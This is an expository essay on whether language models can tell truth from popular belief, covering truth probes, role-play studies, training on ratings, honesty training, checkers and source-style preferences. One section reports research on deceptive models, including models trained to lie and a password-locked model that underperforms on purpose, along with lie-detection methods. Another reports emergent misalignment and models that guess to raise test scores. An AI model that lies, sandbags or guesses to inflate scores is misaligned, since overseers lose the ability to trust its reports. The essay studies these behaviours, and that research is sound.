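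Newer work explains some of the early failures. Poulis and colleagues fitted a separate probe to every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using statements like "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10, the probes got nearly all negated statements backwards, marking true ones as false and false ones as true. In the middle layers, the probes worked on statements with and without negation. The early layers may represent only that Paris and France go together, and later layers may compute whether the sentence is true. This can't fully explain the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found, though, because they used some of the last layers of their model.

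The probes did less well when judging a statement took several steps, such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany. According to Poulis and colleagues, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) similarly found that probes carried over well to simple logical combinations of statements but less well to harder sets of questions. This limitation is serious here because a model would often need several steps to find that a popular belief conflicts with evidence from elsewhere.

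Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, ethics and fiction. Probes fitted to any one kind worked well on the other four. We should use the word "truth" loosely here, because a probe fitted to facts about the world also gives high scores to statements like "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which is true only in a story.

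The same probes had an AUC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. A probe fitted to all the kinds of statement together did well on all of them, so the model's activity contains a shared direction, but the researchers needed labelled examples of these lies to find it. Post-training seems partly responsible for the poor result on sycophantic lies. In the base version of the largest model, probes fitted to other kinds of truth reached an AUC of 0.74 on these lies, compared with 0.62 in the chat version.

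The probes also did poorly when the model was pretending. Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user then expected false statements, so they labeled the true ones as lies. A probe that tracked only truth would get these labels backwards, with an AUC near 0, and a probe that tracked what the user expected would score near 1. The actual AUC was again about 0.55, so neither description fits.

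### The deciding case

To find out whether a probe tracks truth or popular belief, we need statements on which the two differ.

| Statement | True? | Widely believed? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No |
| Bats are blind | No | Yes |
| Bananas are berries, in the botanical sense | Yes | No |

If we fit a probe to 500 statements like the first and 500 like the second, it could get all 1,000 right by tracking either truth or popular belief. Success on a new topic wouldn't tell us which one it tracks if the new statements were also uncontroversial. On statements like the last two, a probe that tracks truth would get everything right, and one that tracks popular belief would get everything wrong. Marks and Tegmark say that their statements can't separate truth from what people commonly believe.

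Even this table doesn't separate truth from what experts believe, since biologists know about bats and bananas. To separate them, we would need a false statement that today's experts accept, and we have no way to label one. Past beliefs that we now know are false come closer to what we need, such as the belief of many nineteenth-century physicists that an ether carries light.

### Models playing historical figures

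In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used such beliefs to study what happens inside a model that plays someone from the past. They chose ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five typical characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each, they had Claude write 120 false claims the person would have accepted and 120 on similar subjects the person would have rejected. One of the claims Darwin would have accepted was about the ether. All the claims are false, so a difference between the two sets' scores can't come from a difference in truth.

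In Llama 3.3 70B with no persona, accepted claims averaged −1.10 on the probe's raw scale and rejected claims −0.97, while claims that were true both then and now averaged +0.41. The probe therefore did not score falsehoods higher when educated people had once believed them. A second probe separated accepted from rejected claims with 95.2% accuracy, so the model did represent what each person would have believed. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular (cosine −0.003). This is the clearest evidence that a model can represent truth separately from a persona's opinion.

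Sturgeon and colleagues then used several methods to make the models adopt the characters. When a prompt described a character, Llama identified itself as that character every time. After light fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, it did so 98.4% of the time. A more thorough method, Open Character Training, also taught the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character's worldview.

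For comparison, they trained models on bad medical advice. Such training is known to cause emergent misalignment, a tendency to misbehave in areas far beyond the subject of the training. Llama then gave harmful answers to 6% of open-ended questions, up from none.

They scaled the truth scores so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, and fitted a new probe to each retrained model. They also tested the models' behaviour. In one test, they told a model that had just made a false claim, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, they asked the model a question whose answer depended on the claim.

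| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Change in truth score | Stood by false claims | Reasoned from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After light fine-tuning, the model spoke as Darwin but usually retracted his mistaken beliefs when challenged, often while staying in the role. It maintained his true beliefs 65% of the time. The accepted falsehoods still averaged 0.43 on the truth scale, compared with 0.86 for claims that were true then and now.

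When Sturgeon and colleagues prompted the model to play a character, the truth scores of accepted claims rose by 0.86 relative to those of rejected claims, and the gain appeared for all 15 characters. Light fine-tuning produced a similar relative gain of 0.93. Playing a role therefore had some effect on the truth scores. That does not mean the model came to treat the accepted claims as true, because the 0.86 is on a different scale from the figures in the table, and the scores of accepted claims stayed close to those of rejected ones.

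The +0.05 is for the historical figures' false beliefs, while the +0.28 is for denials of atrocities and praise for the people who ordered them. Some statements in the second group, such as the claim that Hitler was a visionary leader, are value judgements as much as factual claims, so the larger change may partly reflect what the misaligned model approved of. Scores for neutral falsehoods hardly moved, so the model had not lost the ability to tell true from false in general.

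The figure for Open Character Training is also hard to compare, because the paper describes it as a change in score in one place and as a difference between accepted and rejected claims in another. The behavioural rates for emergent misalignment cover a wider range of falsehoods than its truth score does.

The amount of training doesn't explain the result, because models given the same amount of character training still changed less than the misaligned ones. The probes also predicted behaviour to some extent. Across the lightly fine-tuned models, the chance that a model would stand by a claim rose from about 7% for claims with low truth scores to 27% for those with high ones.

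Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how coherent a statement is, or how likely it is to appear in text, rather than belief. They fitted the probes to simple facts and then applied them to plausible-sounding errors, where they may measure something else. They found that the two directions are at right angles, which is good evidence against the truth probe tracking what the character would endorse. The probe could still be tracking what modern writers accept, because modern books also say that the ether does not exist.

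### Can a probe show that a model beats its writers?

A probe's score depends on labels that people assign. Suppose experts label 100 claims as true or false and get five wrong. A probe that tracked the truth perfectly would score 95%, because its correct answers on those five claims would be marked as mistakes. A probe that tracked expert opinion would score 100%, so the test would rank the less accurate probe higher.

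Such disagreements are hard to interpret even if we suspect some labels are wrong, because the model may be mistaken too. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that researchers use correct answers as a stand-in for what a model knows. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that probes trained on true and false statements may follow the model's own judgement, even when that judgement is wrong. The probes' scores helped predict when a model would take back an answer.

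Other evidence suggests that this judgement depends on the text the model learned from. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth direction to Qwen3-32B and used it as a probe on 15 models, including versions that had learned from text about rival worlds. The probe still separated ordinary true and false statements well, with a median AUC of 0.96. In all 12 testable cases, negating the claims lowered the scores for a version's own world and raised them for the other three worlds. We would expect this if the probe classifies claims about a version's own world as true. If the people who wrote a model's training text all shared a mistake, a probe might likewise classify the mistake as true.

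Probes can therefore show that a model separates the truth from the opinion of a character it is playing, or from a popular belief that better-informed writers have corrected. To show that a model tells true from false better than everyone who wrote its training text, we would need labels that don't depend on what those writers believed. Arithmetic can supply such labels, because a computer can check the answers, but the probes that Poulis and colleagues fitted to simple facts generalized poorly to arithmetic.

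Researchers could also use old disputes that experts have since settled, such as the one over continental drift. They could take a model whose training text ends in 1930, fit a probe to statements that nobody disputed at the time, such as the locations of cities, and see how the probe scores the disputed claims. The labels for these claims would come from evidence that neither the model nor the people who wrote its training text had seen.

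## What does training beyond imitation add?

The chatbots people ask for facts have had post-training, unlike base models, which few people use. Many can also write out their reasoning, search the web and run programs. If such a chatbot rejects a mistake that most writers made, the answer alone doesn't show whether that came from the writers' text or from something added later. To find out, we need to know where each addition's information about truth comes from.

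### Learning from human ratings

In the usual method, raters read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices and gives any answer y a score r(y). Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores while staying close to its earlier probabilities. If p(y) is the probability of an answer before this training, the ideal result is

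q(y) = p(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where β controls how close the model stays and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Training on human ratings multiplies the odds a model learned in pretraining. Suppose a model gives 30% to the truth about a medicine and 70% to a myth, and training multiplies the odds of the answer raters prefer by 9. If raters prefer the truth, its odds rise from 3:7 to 27:7, a probability of 79%. If they believe the myth, the truth's odds fall to 3:63, a probability of 5%.

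The raters supply very little of the medical knowledge. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so 100,000 choices carry at most 12.5 kilobytes, or a few pages of text. But this is enough to show a model which writers to follow. If raters keep preferring answers that read like a textbook to ones that read like a forum post, the model may start to follow textbooks on subjects that nobody rated, which fits Evans's idea of a weighted vote.

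Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which training on ratings reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Raters can look things up, and most of these myths have well-known corrections. But a rater who can't check an answer may judge it by how pleasant or confident it sounds. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists this among the causes of overconfidence, because the training rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions, for example, closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for the answers it produces), but not afterwards.

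### Why do models still guess?

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved the first version of the result about birthdays. As *Innovation* (2026) restates it, if facts follow no pattern, a calibrated model will invent them at about the rate new ones would appear in further text. This applies to models that imitate their training text. A post-trained model could avoid inventing facts by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that answered only from a database and a calculator, and declined every other question, would never invent anything.

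"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep guessing because of the way people grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." Suppose two models take a test with 100 questions. Both know 60 of the answers, and on the other 40 their best guess is right a quarter of the time. A model that always answers will score about 70, while one that answers only when it knows will score 60.

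| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score with 3 points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |
| Answers only when it knows | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

The model that guesses scores higher under the usual grading, although it has no more information than the other model and makes 30 false statements. A developer who wants high scores will therefore prefer it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

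They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t, and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability c can then expect

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. A threshold of 75% gives the three-point penalty in the table. Some American and Indian exams have deducted points for wrong answers for the same reason.

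This grading would change how often a model makes false statements, but not how well it can tell true from false. To answer only when its chance of being right is above the threshold, the model needs a good estimate of that chance, and training on ratings can make the estimate less accurate.

### Training a model to be honest

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studied how to make models say what they already know. It used five situations in which Claude models often gave false answers despite evidence that they knew the right ones. Two used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as released. For example, it answered some two-option questions correctly when the user asked neutrally but wrongly when the user wanted to steal a neighbour's wifi password. The other three used models trained to lie or to hide something, including one trained to solve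 mathematics problems well only when the prompt contained a password.

The researchers then trained the models on conversations about other things. In one, an assistant told to play down car problems has advised a driver not to worry about grinding brakes, and it admits when asked that this wasn't honest. This training raised the average share of honest answers in the five situations from 27% to 52%, and prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. Training on unrelated material such as computer code worked clearly less well, so the models weren't simply forgetting how to lie.

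None of this training contained answers to the test questions, so the models must have had the knowledge already. But the 27% doesn't measure how often Claude lies in ordinary use. In the situation with harmful requests, Wang and colleagues kept only questions that the model got wrong, so its starting rate was 0% by design.

The password results are also harder to interpret. A model that gets a problem wrong without the password may not have worked out the right answer. When the researchers had this model write the user's next message, the imagined user rejected 77% of its wrong solutions, but also 40% of its right ones. So the model could recognise its mistakes to some extent, but not reliably.

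Wang and colleagues also tried to detect the lies. Asking a model whether its statements were true gave an average AUC of 0.82, and asking the version with honesty training gave 0.88. Truth probes did worse than these simple questions. None of these methods would help with a mistake that the model shares with the people who wrote its training text, because even an honest model would repeat it.

### Working out the consequences

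A model that writes out its reasoning can correct some mistakes that many writers share, without learning any new facts. Suppose many writers claim that the heart beats a million times a day. A model that has also learned that a resting pulse is about 70 beats a minute can calculate 70 × 60 × 24 = 100,800 and reject the claim, even if no writer disputed it.

Kalai and colleagues give an example where the question itself contained the facts needed to answer it. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered two or three each time. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Such models receive the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP" and "SEE", so the letters are not directly visible. Writing out the letters divided the question into a series of easy ones.

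Writing out an intermediate step also helped in the invented-facts experiment by Abreu and colleagues. But reasoning depends on which premises the model accepts. The model that wrote down the right baking temperature, for example, then dismissed it. A model trained on real text may also have learned several false claims that support each other, and comparing them would make it more confident in all of them.

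### Search, tools and medical tests

Search gives a model text that it never trained on, including reports of events after its training cutoff. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach its o3 and o4-mini models how and when to use tools. But search results are also written by people, so they can contain the same myths as the training text. A program that the model writes and runs, however, can return a result that nobody has written down.

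In medical diagnosis, a system that can ask for evidence has outscored physicians. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced new test results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents discuss a patient. It starts from the patient's first complaint, asks questions, orders tests and decides when it has enough information for a diagnosis. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, it correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, it scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

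The discussion among agents contributed only a small part of this lead. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* and Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* give the scores of single models with a short prompt on the very hard cases:

| Model | Short prompt | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% |
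| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% |

With a short prompt, even Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the three models, beat the physicians. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO made almost no difference to how well GPT-5 or GPT-5.5 performed.

The system learned about the patient from test results, but it needed medical knowledge to choose the tests and interpret them. The physicians could order tests too, so the gap probably reflects differences in medical knowledge. Spider's Web's *Nowa AI Microsoftu zmiażdżyła lekarzy w testach. Wyniki przerażają* (2026) reports that physicians without reference materials scored only 22.3%, so access to medical writing made a large difference to their scores. A model is trained on far more of this writing than any one doctor has read. This looks like the advantage Cunningham describes, where an imitator combines the knowledge of many specialists.

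The study included no specialists, who would normally handle such cases, so it provides little evidence about how the models compare with them. The cases were also written descriptions, without scans to interpret or patients who leave things out. The journal publishes the diagnosis with each case, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. This is less likely for the emergency cases, which came from a hospital database with restricted access, and the gap there was still more than 33 points. The system outperformed typical doctors, but the test could not show that it knew something no doctor did, because somebody had already found the diagnosis that counted as correct in every case.

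### Rewards from a checker

For some questions, a program can decide whether an answer is right. A calculator can check a sum, tests can check software, and a proof checker can check every step of a mathematical argument. Reinforcement learning can use the result as the reward, for example 1 for an answer that passes and 0 for one that fails.

With a checker, the formula for ratings still applies, but r(y) no longer depends on what anybody believes. If 70% of writers make the same mistake in a calculation, training on ratings will strengthen the mistake when the raters share it, while training with a calculator will weaken it even if nobody has ever noticed it. A checker can therefore correct shared errors, which pooling can't remove.

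Imitation still matters because the checker can reward only answers that the model produces. If one attempt in 1,000 is correct on average, 1,000 attempts have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of including a correct one. If one in a billion is correct, 1,000 attempts will almost certainly include none, and the model will learn nothing from the problem. Pretraining has to make good attempts common enough to appear in this later training. Training on easier problems may then make the steps needed for harder ones more common.

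Most disputed claims have no automatic checker. A program would need evidence from the world to tell whether Roman concrete absorbed methane or whether a medicine works. Even where a checker exists, it may test the wrong thing, as when a program passes every test its developers wrote but fails in ordinary use.

### Results that no writer had

In mathematics, a system can surpass everyone who wrote its training text, and a proof can show that it has. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture is, roughly, that waves can't stay extremely focused for long. РБК-Україна's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* reports that mathematicians proved it in two dimensions in 2019. OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension on 18 October, and by the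 next day the proof was in Lean, a programming language that checks each logical step.

The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture concerns how little space a needle needs to point in every direction. Mathematicians had worked on the three-dimensional version for five decades before Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved it in 2025. One expert quoted in Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025) said that such a result comes once in a century.

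Proving a conjecture shows great ability, but it is not the best evidence that a system can reject what the people who wrote its training text believed. Mathematicians usually propose a conjecture because they expect it to be true. Anyone who had said the local smoothing conjecture was true would have been right, even without understanding why.

Refutations are better evidence. OpenAI's announcement included its system's proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, and the proof passed the check in Lean. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve a certain kind of logic problem grows exponentially with the problem's size. Computer scientists had long assumed it was true, and hundreds of research papers relied on it, according to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*. A model that gave the majority answer would have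 endorsed the hypothesis.

An earlier refutation shows more clearly what came from the training text. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a sheet of paper can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* describes how an OpenAI model found a better arrangement using algebraic number theory, a field that seemed to have little to do with the problem. Its arrangement gains about 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI says the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics.

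According to Thomas Bloom, one of those mathematicians, a person would have needed to work on the problem for a long time, try to prove Erdős wrong, think of moving his construction into more complex number systems, and know the specialised theory of those systems to find the proof. That theory had been in the literature for decades, so the model could have learned it by imitation. The willingness to pursue an unpopular answer for a long time is harder to trace to the training text. Later training that rewards correct results could encourage that willingness, because it rewards a successful disproof as much as a proof.

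The amount of searching also matters. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down. That many agents can try many approaches that people would have dismissed, and a checker can discard the failures.

A Lean check guarantees that a formal proof follows from its assumptions, but not that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended or that an accompanying paper contains the same argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match its written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. People still have to compare the formal statement with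 the original question, but this is much easier than finding a proof.

These results show that learning mostly from human text doesn't confine a system to what humans know. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because the axioms and definitions already determine whether a statement can be proved. A model can in principle derive a new theorem from what people wrote by reasoning alone, but it couldn't work out a minor poet's date of birth that way if every record of it were wrong.

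### Separating imitation from later training

We can't tell from a finished system's accuracy how much of that accuracy comes from pretraining. To find out, researchers would need to test the same model after pretraining and after each later stage of training, using questions for which they also know how often the people who wrote the training text were right.

| Version of the same model | What a change from the row above would measure |
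|---|---|
| Base model at a temperature of 1 | Starting point, to compare with the average writer |
| Base model's most probable answer | The effect of pooling |
| After training on human ratings | Raters' judgement, including their mistakes |
| After training on checked answers | The checker's signal |
| With written-out reasoning | Consequences the model works out |
| With search and tools | New evidence |

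Each version of the model should answer in the same form. A base model may continue a question with more questions, whether or not it has learned the answer. The researchers could avoid this by giving it a few example questions with answers, or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to a claim and its denial. The most informative questions would be those that most writers get wrong. If the base model already prefers the right answers to these, imitation is enough to correct some shared errors. If only the later versions do, the improvement comes from the raters, the reasoning or the checker.

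For problems with checkable answers, researchers should also give the base model many attempts. If the trained model solves a problem on its first attempt and the base model solves it once in 1,000 attempts, later training has made the model much more likely to produce a solution it could already produce. If the base model fails in a million attempts, later training has probably added a new ability.

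Comparisons of models before and after this further training have mixed results. Base models did slightly better than their chat versions on BrainBench, and GPT-4 was better calibrated before reinforcement learning, but chatbots do better than base models on TruthfulQA. These results would make sense if later training mainly helps with myths that people have already corrected, but makes a model's probabilities reflect the evidence in its text somewhat less well. However, the comparisons used different models and questions.

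The experiment should also use a base model whose training text ends before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The web now contains a lot of text from chatbots, including explanations of results that reasoning models found, so a newer model trained on it would pick up some effects of reasoning and checkers by imitation.

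## What tests separate judging truth from imitating style?

A model that scores well on factual questions may be picking claims that are true, or it may be picking claims written the way reliable writers write, with correct spelling, a neutral tone and the vocabulary of textbooks and newspapers. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes the second view. It argues that language models substitute plausible wording for evaluation, so users feel they know something although nobody has judged the claim. To find out which view is right, we need cases where the two predict different answers.

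### Style is evidence too

Such cases are hard to find because people who check their facts also tend to write carefully. Suppose that on some subject, formal statements are right 90% of the time and casual ones 60%, with independent errors. Given one statement of each kind, the chance that only the formal one is right is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the chance that only the casual one is right is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. If the two disagree and exactly one is right, it is the formal one about 86% of the time, so a judge who knows nothing else about the subject should choose it.

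A model that ignored style would therefore be a worse judge. The two hypotheses predict different choices only when there is other evidence. Suppose style favours the formal statement by 6 to 1, but facts elsewhere in the training text favour the casual one by 20 to 1. Someone who combines all the evidence gets odds of 20 to 6 for the casual statement, which makes it 77% likely to be right. A model that only follows style will still choose the formal one.

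A good judge would also give style less weight as it became less informative. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that language models write in a fairly formal register even when the prompt doesn't call for one. As chatbots write more of the web, more mistakes will probably appear in polished prose. If formal statements were right only 70% of the time, the odds in the example would be 0.28 to 0.18. The formal statement would then be right in only 61% of disputes, and a model that had learned the old odds would give formality too much weight.

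### Training on conflicting biographies

The cleanest way to measure the effect of style is to remove all other evidence. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Formality is Favored* by inventing 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study and employer. They wrote two contradictory sets of facts about each person and presented each set in five short biographies, using one style for the first set and another for the second. Then they trained Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on all ten biographies of each person, and checked which version of each fact the model gave a higher probability in a short, plain sentence.

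| Comparison | How often the model preferred the first style's facts |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Good or poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |

If the model had no preference, every figure would be about 50%. The effect of style was moderate and varied a lot between facts. The model preferred the newspaper-style version to the novel-style one for 80% of birth dates but only 55% of employers. When Li and colleagues wrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, the model still preferred the newspaper version 64.8% of the time, so it wasn't just matching the style of the test. In another model family, Pythia, larger models preferred newspapers more strongly. Some of this preference is sensible, since one of the novel-style biographies began with "Once upon a time".

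Li and colleagues then tested where the preference came from. They started each biography with the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups. For some of the people, they added neutrally worded biographies that agreed with one group or the other. For the rest, the model saw only one biography from each group. When nine in ten of the neutral biographies agreed with the first group, the model also preferred that group's facts about the people who had no neutral biographies. When the neutral biographies supported both groups equally, the model had almost no preference.

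The same method worked on real styles. When newspapers and novels had equal support from other text, the model no longer preferred newspapers, and when support favored the novels nine to one, it preferred the novels. This suggests the model had learned which kinds of text other text tends to confirm, rather than simply trusting formal wording. Dawid and Skene's method similarly identifies the better observers without knowing the right answers.

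That is a reasonable way to choose sources, but it has the same weakness as their method, because agreement can come from a shared error. The experiment also covers only further training of a finished model, since repeating it during pretraining would have cost too much. Because the facts were invented, it doesn't show whether the model would have followed the newspaper against strong evidence.

### A truthful persona

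A preference for certain sources would help most if a model could extend it to new subjects. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models do this by inferring a persona, or type of writer, from the text. Public health agencies and careful newspapers share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model could group them together, recognise when a passage calls for this type of writer, and continue as such a writer would.

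The first piece of evidence comes from Alpaca, an early open chatbot. Researchers fitted a probe to the model's internal activity while it read a question from TruthfulQA, before it had produced any of the answer. The probe predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65%, better than guessing. (F1 combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.) Since the activity contained nothing about the answer, the probe must have picked up something in the question, such as its style or a false assumption.

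Joshi and colleagues also trained Alpaca on true answers to four fifths of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. The training answers contained no facts that would help with the test questions.

| Training | Truthful answers, rated by a model | Truthful answers, rated by people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary trivia | 24.4% | 15.2% |

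Training on trivia did not help, so the gain didn't come from practice at answering questions. The model probably had much of the relevant knowledge already, and training changed which answers it gave. But it may also have learned to deny whatever a question assumed, since "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, as Joshi and colleagues point out. On a second collection of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error of about ten points. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%, a drop larger than that margin.

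Researchers trained small models on equations from an artificial world to see how a persona could arise. Each operator had two possible meanings, one of which was randomly chosen to be true. Some simulated writers used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and others at most 20%. The model learned to distinguish these two groups. If a new writer had matched either group on three operators, the model predicted that the writer would also match that group on a fourth. When the writers did not form such groups, the model's predictions showed no clear pattern.

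Probes recovered the true answer from the model's activity at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, whoever was writing. The model therefore seems to have computed both answers and then produced the one that fit the writer. This would explain how a little training can make a chatbot more truthful.

However, the experiment can't show that models prefer truth, because "true" was only a label for one group's habits. The model learned to tell the two groups apart but couldn't find out which was right. In real text, agreement with other evidence might show which group is right, as it did for the invented newspapers. Joshi and colleagues accept that the features behind a persona could be superficial, and that under their hypothesis a model has no way to be right about a subject if it has seen no true statements about it.

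### How models rate sources

A model might also follow reputation, and a source can have a good reputation even if its writing is poor and its claims are false. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had six models label 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. They compared the labels with ratings by NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites. The models labelled as unreliable 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They were less accurate on the reliable sites, and two models labelled about a third of these unreliable.

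When the researchers gave the models only a site's address, Gemini's F1 score fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. So most of the models' agreement with the experts did not depend on reading the page. The models had presumably learned the sites' reputations from what other people wrote about them, although an address can also contain hints.

The models' mistakes are better evidence of whether they rely on superficial cues. They wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning sites more often than reliable sites of the centre or left. Loru and colleagues suggest that extreme political language and misinformation often occur together in training text, and that this leads models to distrust accurate sites that use some of the same language. If so, the models judged these sites by their language even though it didn't indicate that they were unreliable.

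They also asked 50 people without special expertise to rate Italian news sites, following the same procedure as a system built on Gemini. Both began by ranking criteria for judging a site and put factual accuracy at the top. Among the other criteria, people gave more weight to emotional language and professional writing, while Gemini gave more weight to whether a site discloses its owners. The people's verdicts had almost no relation to NewsGuard's. Gemini caught all the unreliable sites, but it also rejected 77% of the sites that people considered reliable. This comparison covers only 27 sites.

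By this ranking, people relied more on style than the models did, although Loru and colleagues conclude that plausibility replaces verification in the models' judgements. The ranking is weak evidence, because stated criteria may not be the ones that affect a verdict. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) compared models' answers about the credibility of sources with the sources they followed. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the two pointed significantly in opposite directions.

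Schuster and colleagues measured the effect of source labels with style removed. They gave 13 open models two tables with conflicting facts about an invented person, place or product, and named a source for each table. Eleven preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. This preference makes sense when the source is the only evidence available.

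Repetition could reverse the models' preference for official sources. When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice, the models came to prefer it to the government's, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. Showing the same table under two different users' names produced a shift of 34 points, but naming both users above a single table produced a shift of only 6. A model that judged truth would respond more to a second user than to a second copy of the table, because only the second user adds evidence. Asking the models to ignore repetition was not enough to correct this. Further training reduced the effect by up to 79% in one small model, which kept most of its preference for official sources.

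Models can also be less sensitive to style than people. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models pairs of real web passages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They edited the passages to see what would make a model adopt a passage's answer. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect and sometimes hurt. Adding a sentence at the top saying the passage was about the question helped a lot, although the sentence contained no evidence.

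This is compatible with the biographies experiment, because Wan and colleagues made small edits to passages in a prompt, while Li and colleagues compared very different styles in training text, and a model may handle the two differently. Wan's models were also older, from 2023. In a newer comparison, *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people and three models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the logic of comments on news headlines. Labels attributing a comment to a person or an AI biased the people more than the models.

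### Judging whether a writer is honest

In some tasks, style is almost the only evidence. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) asked people and language models whether the writers of various messages were telling the truth. People were right 50% to 53% of the time, close to chance. They judged 59% to 64% of the messages honest, while the models judged 67% to 99% honest, depending on the prompt.

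Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) repeated the test in *Reasoning Isn't Enough* with newer models and 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. The first row below gives Markowitz and Hancock's result for an older model, which they tested on a wider range of texts.

| Model, with a neutral prompt | Judged honest | Honest texts recognised | Lies recognised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99% | 99.8% | 1% | 51% |
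| GPT-4.1 | 94.5% | 99% | 10% | 54.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.5% | 92% | 33% | 62.5% |
| o3 | 57.5% | 75% | 59% | 67% |

Recognising 99% of honest reviews doesn't show that a model can detect deception, because a program that judged every review honest would recognise 100% of them. When Barkett and colleagues warned the models that a review might be deceptive, o3's accuracy rose to 74.5%, while GPT-4.1 still judged 93% of the reviews honest. Models trained to reason were less likely on average to judge a review honest, but DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 was a clear exception. Under the neutral prompt, it judged 92.5% of the reviews honest, compared with only 60% for DeepSeek's V3, yet the two were about equally accurate.

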